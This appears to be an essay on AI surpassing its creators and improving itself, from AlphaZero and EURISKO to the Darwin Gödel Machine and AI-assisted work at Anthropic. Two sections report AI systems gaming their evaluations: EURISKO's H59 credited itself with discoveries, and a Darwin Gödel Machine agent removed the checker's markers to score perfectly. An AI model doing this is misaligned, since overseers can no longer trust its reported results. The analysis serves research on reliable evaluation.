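In AlphaGo Zero's training, each new version played the best one so far and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. AlphaZero's training dropped this test and kept updating a single network. After training, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play a leading program in each game it had learned, with 100 games per opponent and one minute per move.

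| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised processors, which generated the games. During matches, however, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. It compensated by concentrating on promising moves. During training, it also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

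Silver and colleagues list the information about the games that they gave AlphaZero. It included the complete rules, with how to score a finished game, and a way of representing the board and moves as grids. It also included roughly how many legal moves a position offers, which determined how much the program explored, and a typical game length, beyond which the researchers stopped chess and shogi games and counted them as draws. The researchers also wrote the learning and search procedures. They supplied no human games, opening moves or guidance about which positions are good.

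A match between AlphaZero and its programmers was unnecessary because a chess computer had beaten the human world champion in 1997, and chess programs had improved for another twenty years before AlphaZero beat one of the best of them.

### Surpassing the players in the training data

AlphaZero could play better than people because it learned from the results of its own games. A program that only imitates people doesn't get this correction, so one might expect it to be no better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*.

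Researchers trained small language models on about a billion chess games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another on games between players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1,500. They did not give the models the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three of its weaker settings, to establish the model's rating on the same scale as the players'.

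The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move about as often as the players in its data did. Near 0, it almost always chooses the move to which it gives the highest probability. At the lowest temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

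Zhang and colleagues explain the gains as a majority vote. Suppose many players face a position with one good move. Each player finds it half the time and otherwise picks at random among five bad moves, so each bad move is played 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players perfectly is also right half the time. A model that always picks their most common move is right every time, because their mistakes are spread over five moves and the good move is more common than any of them.

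The researchers proved that an exact imitator cannot do better than the best player if every player contributes equally to every position. This agrees with Zenil's result that copying has no direction of improvement. Choosing the most likely move departs from exact copying. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average. The improvement was much larger in a few positions, where avoiding a blunder probably decided the game.

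A vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters make, so if 60% of players fall into the same trap, the model will too. This may be why the third model failed, since players in its data chose less varied moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a careless player rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 differs from one rated 2,000 in more than carelessness.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find. A committee of the same players could presumably gain much of this advantage by voting on each move. Still, the experiment shows that a program can outperform every individual whose work it learned from, without being given any measure of success during training.

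### Whether skill at games is intelligence

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that skill at one game is not intelligence. AlphaZero only partly answers this objection. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

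Language models are a better test case, because one trained model can attempt many kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, does mathematics, writes software and operates ordinary computer programs. In its announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI corrected errors in the set and published the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026. It has 43 problems, and few people could solve more than a handful of them. But the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a program could discover something people had not.

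### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems avoid this difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most difficult and interesting. A problem qualified only if a person's solution to it would be worth publishing in a leading journal.

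To solve a problem, a program has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Like the test for the factors of 8,051, the checker does not contain the answer. In the standard test, a model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. It can use mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers, but has no internet access or human guidance.

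Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other recent models solved none. One solution was a counterexample that cost $218 and took 15 hours. The other was a proof that cost $247 and took 16 hours. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different arrangements of the software, which brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

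The scores probably understate mathematical ability because proofs must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, its argument took 18 pages. A Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original argument could cite. A model may therefore find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

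By 29 October 2026, people or programs had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. This total is much higher than the one in the standard test, but the two are not comparable. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for example, presents selected results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years, which shows what a program can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

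A program can also solve an open problem without a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. They regard three others, including the unit distance conjecture, as a turning point because mathematicians had written many papers about them. But this kind of test cannot settle benjayk's claim that no program could invent the axioms of the natural numbers, because the checker accepts only proofs from Lean's standard axioms and gives no credit for proposing new ones.

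### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Knowledge that a model can absorb from papers helps in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, is meant to measure learning where such knowledge helps much less. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve every game.

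ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games Astra completed.

The standard harness gives all models the same simple connection and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that two such settings tripled an earlier model's scores.

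The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher score to declare an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing different companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The right score for comparing Astra with people is less clear. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the second harness gives Astra something similar, but the higher score then measures the model together with memory software that engineers designed for it.

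ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it used the median number of actions among people who completed the level as the human standard. With OpenAI's features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leaving out people who gave up makes the standard harder to beat, but it still reflects typical players, not the best ones or OpenAI's engineers.

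ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, while much human work involves chance and lacks fixed rules and definite goals. An engineer may have to decide which problem is worth solving or persuade colleagues to accept a solution, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure either ability.

### Surpassing programmers and improving without limit

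These results refute the claim that a program cannot be better at a task than its programmers. AlphaZero's makers could not play chess at its level. Before August 2026, nobody, including OpenAI's engineers, had solved any of the 68 Erdős problems, although the engineers had access to the same mathematical literature as Astra. Astra then solved two without human guidance.

These results do not show that Astra is more intelligent than its programmers over every set of tasks. For that, Astra would have to score at least as high as they did on every task, and with the standard harness it still fell well short of a full score on games that people can solve. Nobody has published a comparison of Astra with the people who built it on a broad range of tests.

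The evidence about self-improvement is weaker, because a program can surpass its programmer and then stop improving. Samuel's program did roughly this. It chose among the features on its list but could not invent new ones, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Its later progress came partly from Samuel's own work. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a new way of combining features and a more efficient search. The program played much better but still could not beat the masters.

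AlphaZero comes closer to recursive self-improvement, since a better network improves the search, and a better search improves the network. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the outer loop that runs the search and retrains the network. AlphaZero never changed the learning procedure, the design of the network or the definition of winning. Its 44 million games made it better at chess but no better at designing programs that learn.

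A test score measures a finished model. Astra solved an Erdős problem, which shows that it can search for proofs effectively, and the same skill might help it improve a learning procedure. To find out, researchers have to give a program that task and measure how well the resulting program learns.

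## Experiments in which programs discover better programs

In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began trying to build a program that would find better heuristics, including heuristics for finding heuristics. Later researchers have had programs search for learning algorithms, faster versions of existing software, and improvements to their own code. In all these experiments, people decided at least part of what the search could change and what counted as better, and the results depended heavily on those decisions.

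### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's first discovery program, AM, looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with 243 heuristics and some simple concepts about sets. Each concept included a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM altered and combined these programs, and used its heuristics to select which results to work on further.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM reached two of its best-known results. One heuristic made a new concept from the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one also belonged to the other. Some but not all ways of factoring a number are pairs, and AM arrived at the primes through the numbers whose factorizations are all pairs, such as 7 = 1 × 7. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting group of inputs. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, then compared the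 sums with the even numbers and proposed Goldbach's conjecture.

AM also reached something like the natural numbers, which benjayk thought no program could invent. Lenat had supplied a test of whether two lists were equal, and AM loosened it to check only whether they had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make all lists of the same length equal. AM replaced every item with the same symbol, so that (dog, cat, cow) and (red, blue, green) both became (T, T, T). It then defined addition and multiplication for these lists.

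This is only a partial counterexample to benjayk. AM got from collections to counting, but it never stated any axioms, and Lenat, not AM, named the lists "Numbers". He later gave the discovery little weight himself, because the concepts a person had chosen for AM to start with included the bag (a collection that can contain the same thing twice), which suits arithmetic very well.

Then AM ran out of discoveries. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that AM's early definitions were a couple of lines long, and a small change to two lines of LISP often gives another meaningful mathematical concept because LISP is so close to mathematics. Later definitions took up half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. Haase also found that CANONIZE worked only once, because the lists it produced had no structure that it could work on again. He concluded that a discovery program stalls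 unless its new concepts can feed back into the procedure that made them.

Lenat's remedy was EURISKO, which treated heuristics as concepts too, so that heuristics could modify other heuristics. One heuristic recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a heuristic called H12 and changed an "and" in H12's conditions to "or". The new version met its first condition much more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested them, and permanently kept two, which was a small improvement to its own method of improving.

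Lenat took six years to get this far. At first, each heuristic was made of large blocks of LISP, about 60 lines on average, and changing them almost always made them useless. He divided the blocks into many labelled pieces averaging three lines, each with a definite purpose, and changes began to succeed again. EURISKO also learned to add its own labels, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

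### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a national tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten options each, giving around 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet could include up to a hundred different ones. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles, and looked for rules that would have predicted the winner. It tested these rules on earlier battles and used the successful rules to guide further changes to the fleet.

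After about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. In a typical exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's and lost about 5. After the next exchange, the enemy had 11 ships left and EURISKO had 70. EURISKO won the 1981 tournament, although Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

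EURISKO's designs scored by winning simulated battles under the official rules, and the program found weaknesses in those rules. These weaknesses were useful to exploit in the tournament but would have taught a navy nothing about designing ships. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

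Lenat did a large part of the work. Every morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

### Why progress stopped

One of EURISKO's own heuristics, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Lenat eventually worked out that H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

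Lenat originally made the program's control code editable too, hoping that EURISKO would improve it. Every change EURISKO made to that code produced bugs, which he blamed partly on the program's limited programming knowledge. Small substitutions worked better. EURISKO found that one LISP equality test was a faster, stricter version of another, and swapping them occasionally improved its code, though most of the swaps were useless or harmful.

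In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found everything that was easy to find. EURISKO did best in subjects that few people had explored, such as Traveller and the design of three-dimensional computer chips, where roughly one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

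*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, shifts the explanation of the programs' discoveries from heuristics to representation. If small changes to a notation usually produce sensible ideas, the person who designed the notation has already done some of the discovering. This explains why AM slowed down once it moved beyond the concepts that suited LISP, and why EURISKO needed new kinds of labels to keep going. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed. The paper's explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on the account of Lenat, who wrote both programs.

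### The bootstrap fallacy

After decades of such results, many people in AI and cognitive science dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) traces this view to repeated failures. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI had listed self-improvement as one of seven topics, but half a century of attempts had produced only programs that stopped improving at a low level. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, reached the same limit on complexity as AM and EURISKO.

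People who held this view could also point to animals. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Humans learn rapidly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No known intelligence has improved itself exponentially, so anyone who thinks a machine could do so has to explain how.

Hall accepts that many learning machines stop improving, but denies that every possible one must. He compares the bootstrap fallacy to concluding from existing factories that no machine could reproduce, even though living cells do. He also thinks some threshold in learning ability must separate people from their nearest relatives. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. This evidence is weaker, since language or larger communities might explain the difference just as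 well.

One of Hall's predictions shows the risk of generalising from the early failures. Automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI, so he expected the first human-level systems to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have since become useful programmers by training on huge amounts of human code. They give a search far better candidate programs than EURISKO could produce by altering a few lines of LISP.

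### Learning algorithms from elementary operations

Random changes could still find learning algorithms if the search was large enough. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, which evolved complete learning algorithms from elementary mathematical operations. Each candidate had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction, and learned from an example. All three started empty. The search repeatedly drew a few candidates from a population, copied the best one with a random change, and discarded the oldest member of the population.

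The search scored each algorithm on how accurately it told two kinds of small picture apart. Evolution rediscovered simple neural networks and the use of gradients to train them, though nobody had put either into the search. It then added refinements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the network's values over the course of training. On pictures held back from the search, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 82% for a small, simple network designed by humans.

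People did choose the operations, the three-part structure, the kinds of mutation and the pictures. As with AM, the choice of operations mattered a lot. A program could multiply two matrices with a single instruction. If the search had been forced to build matrix multiplication out of single additions, it would have needed far longer programs to reach the same algorithm.

### A learning rule that beat human designs

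Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much stronger result in *Nature* in 2025. They searched for a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and learns from the resulting rewards. Under human-designed rules, the learner predicts particular things, such as the total reward it can expect, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. DeepMind instead used a second neural network to set the learner's targets after each batch of experience.

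1. A population of learners plays many different games and updates itself as the second network directs.
2. The researchers' software measures how much reward the learners earn after a series of these updates.
3. It calculates the gradient of that reward with respect to the second network's values.
4. It adjusts the second network and repeats the process.

The learners also made some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the second network gave them a use.

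After training on 57 Atari video games, the discovered rule outscored every human-designed rule in the comparison on those games, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also worked well on sets of games the search had not used, and a version discovered with more varied games did even better. The learning procedure itself had improved, which was not the case with AlphaZero.

But the improvement was limited to the rule that trained the learners, and nobody used that rule to discover the next one. People had designed the second network and the method that trained it, and they had picked the games.

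### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to revise programs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes it as a combination of model-generated code, automated evaluation and evolutionary search. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and suggest edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program and stores those that score well, along with some that differ from the best ones.

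AlphaEvolve's most widely reported discovery is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, which also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. Strassen's method handles 2 × 2 matrices with seven, so applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Mathematicians can apply the new method repeatedly to larger matrices by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. For matrices with about a million rows, ten repetitions would save 1 − (48/49)¹⁰, or roughly 19%, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs. Other methods are faster in theory for extremely large matrices, so this was not a new record for matrix multiplication in general.

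DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

The results most relevant to self-improvement came from applying AlphaEvolve to Google's own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened total training time by 1%. Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's proposed edits, so AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of its own main component.

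This feedback loop exists, but its effect is weak. If ten successive generations each cut training time by 1%, the total saving would be just under 10%. Faster training also doesn't directly make a model better at suggesting edits, although Google could use the saved time to train a larger model. DeepMind reported that each cycle took months.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that modifies its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve usually modifies other programs. A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Unlike the original Gödel machine, this agent evaluates its changes with tests instead of proofs.

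1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it.
2. The parent examines records of its attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

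The first agent could do little more than run commands and replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent could view and change individual lines, make several attempts at a task, and ask a language model to pick the best one. In the main experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, all the agents used the same unchanged model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks while Claude edited the agents.

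Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. These are the scores on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
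| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on self-improvement. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 19 points when the starting agent made all the changes, and letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. The full system also provides direct evidence that the agents got better at modifying agents, since 51.3% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

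The archive made an even bigger difference. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only the current best agent would have abandoned that line.

The score on all of Polyglot rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a smaller gain than the 24 points on the subset. This is unsurprising, because choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks tends to favour one that was lucky on those tasks. The final agent still did much better than Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing for over a year. On SWE-bench Verified, the system matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had confirmed, but not the best commercial agents.

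Some of the improvements worked with other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. But when researchers replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the agent developed on Polyglot, it scored 36.8% on that benchmark, only slightly above the starting agent's 35.6%. Its changes had apparently made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the stronger model did not have.

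SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Prior exposure can't fully explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, since its first and last agents used the same model. However, better tools may have helped the model use what it remembered. The doubled score on Polyglot, which wasn't used to develop the last agent, is better evidence of real improvement.

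### Agents that exploited the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine also repeated EURISKO's problem with H59. Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without running the tool. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and scored its agents with a program that searched the logs for hidden markers. Real tool calls produced the markers, so a marker in Claude's own text showed that Claude was imitating a tool call.

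One agent reduced the false reports without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the checking program with nothing to detect. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents while they modified themselves, because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

A search keeps whatever scores well, and altering the record was an easy way to score well, so neither H59 nor this agent needed any intention to deceive. The risk is greatest when the search can change something that the score depends on. For example, an AlphaEvolve candidate has little control over how many multiplications a method needs, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents controlled the software that recorded their own behaviour.

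### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have built similar systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), released around the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also edits its whole codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SICA's reported improvement as from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Because two separate teams got similar gains, it is less likely that either result was a fluke, though both used the same flawed benchmark.

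Other researchers have concentrated on choosing which agent to modify. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. If agent A scores 45% but its offspring score 30% and 35%, while agent B scores 40% and its offspring score 48% and 52%, B is the better parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. Wang's simulation had assumed the same kind of knowledge, but a real system has to estimate the value from a few computationally demanding tests.

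*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how agents learn from their failures. Earlier systems usually examined one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. The researchers prove that these comparisons speed up improvement in a simplified model where the effects of separate changes add up. Changes to real code often interact, so the proof covers only the easiest case.

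The scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports scores of 56.7% for one later system and 78.3% for another on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. But these systems used different language models, and better models raise the score whether or not the search has improved. A fair comparison would give every system the same model, the same budget and new tasks.

### What people fixed and what programs could change

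An outer loop was present in all these experiments, but the parts that programs could edit varied a good deal.

| System | What the program could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AM | mathematical concepts | the heuristics and the notation |
| EURISKO | concepts, heuristics, labels and control code | a small protected core and the subject's rules, with Lenat also removing bad heuristics |
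| AutoML-Zero | a learning algorithm | the operations, the mutations and the test pictures |
| DeepMind's learning rule | the network that directs learning | that network's design, its training method and the games |
| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of a program, and some of the instructions to its models | the scoring function and the method of selection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own code | the language model, the archive, the choice of parents and the tests |

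Some newer systems have more control over their own modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which adds tools to its own software while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that both improved in more than one field. Lenat had tried much the same thing with EURISKO's control code, but it produced only bugs. The newer systems have language models that can program, the skill he thought EURISKO lacked.

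Other designers have deliberately kept parts of their systems fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* mentions Dream-RSI, which improves its strategy for exploring but leaves the coding agent unchanged. AIDE², another system from 2026, keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation hidden from it, which makes it harder for a rewrite to succeed by exploiting the test.

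It is still unclear how far any of these systems could go. AM stopped making interesting discoveries, and EURISKO slowed down in mathematics. In a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the starting agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the full system was still well short of the best commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have closed the gap, but they say the unchanged language model limits what the system can achieve. Better tools help a model use the abilities it has, but at some point further progress probably requires a better model.

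### A weaker form of the regress argument

These experiments give some support to a weaker version of the regress argument, that every self-improving program so far has needed people to supply part of its outer loop. Even for the systems that can edit their own improvement procedures, people trained the language model and chose the tasks they started with. This is much weaker than benjayk's claim, because nothing in these experiments requires the supplier to know the answers, be human or use a non-algorithmic ability.

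The strongest practical reason for keeping the test outside the program's control is that searches exploit tests they can change. This would be true even if the program were far more intelligent than its designers, and it applies to people too, which is why students don't mark their own exams. Needing an independent test therefore doesn't show that the program lacks some special human faculty.

The weaker argument could become a serious limit if people always had to redesign the outer loop whenever progress stalled, as Lenat did when he replaced AM with EURISKO. Researchers could test this by letting a system choose its own training tasks and rewrite its search procedure, then periodically testing it on problems that other people had kept secret. If its scores kept rising over many rewrites without help, the outer loop would not be holding it back. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the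 tasks evolve along with the agents. They also hope that agents will eventually rewrite the scripts that train their language models, which they did not attempt because the training takes so much computation.

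## How much AI systems now contribute to building AI

AI companies constantly train new language models, unlike the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and by 2026 they were using existing models for much of this work. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sells those models and planned to list its shares in November 2026, so outside checks on its figures are valuable. The most thorough check comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models.

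### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies for research, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, because many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code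 in late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026.

AI systems also do some coding work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to this for that long, so the fixes did not speed up the next model by four years.

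Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher still. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model put their gain at around twelvefold in informal polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

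Even if the estimate of a twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, the company's gain could be much smaller. Suppose 55% of the work of producing a better model goes twelve times faster and the rest goes at the old speed. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time, so the company moves about twice as fast. If the 55% took no time at all, the company would still move only about 2.2 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

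### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic asks every new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. The program must run as fast as possible and still pass a set of correctness checks. The new model rewrites the program, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

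In this task, the model generates programs and tests them with an evaluator that people wrote. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. A person with several weeks might also achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same program.

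In another experiment, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, shared their findings and reached 97%. Their work cost $18,000 in computation and took 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times the hours the two people worked. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

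### Choosing what to try next

Research also requires deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

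The selection favours the models, because the person chose badly in every case. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% overall. The real proportion is unknown, but it greatly affects whether a company could hand such decisions over to the models.

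In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work had reached AL5.

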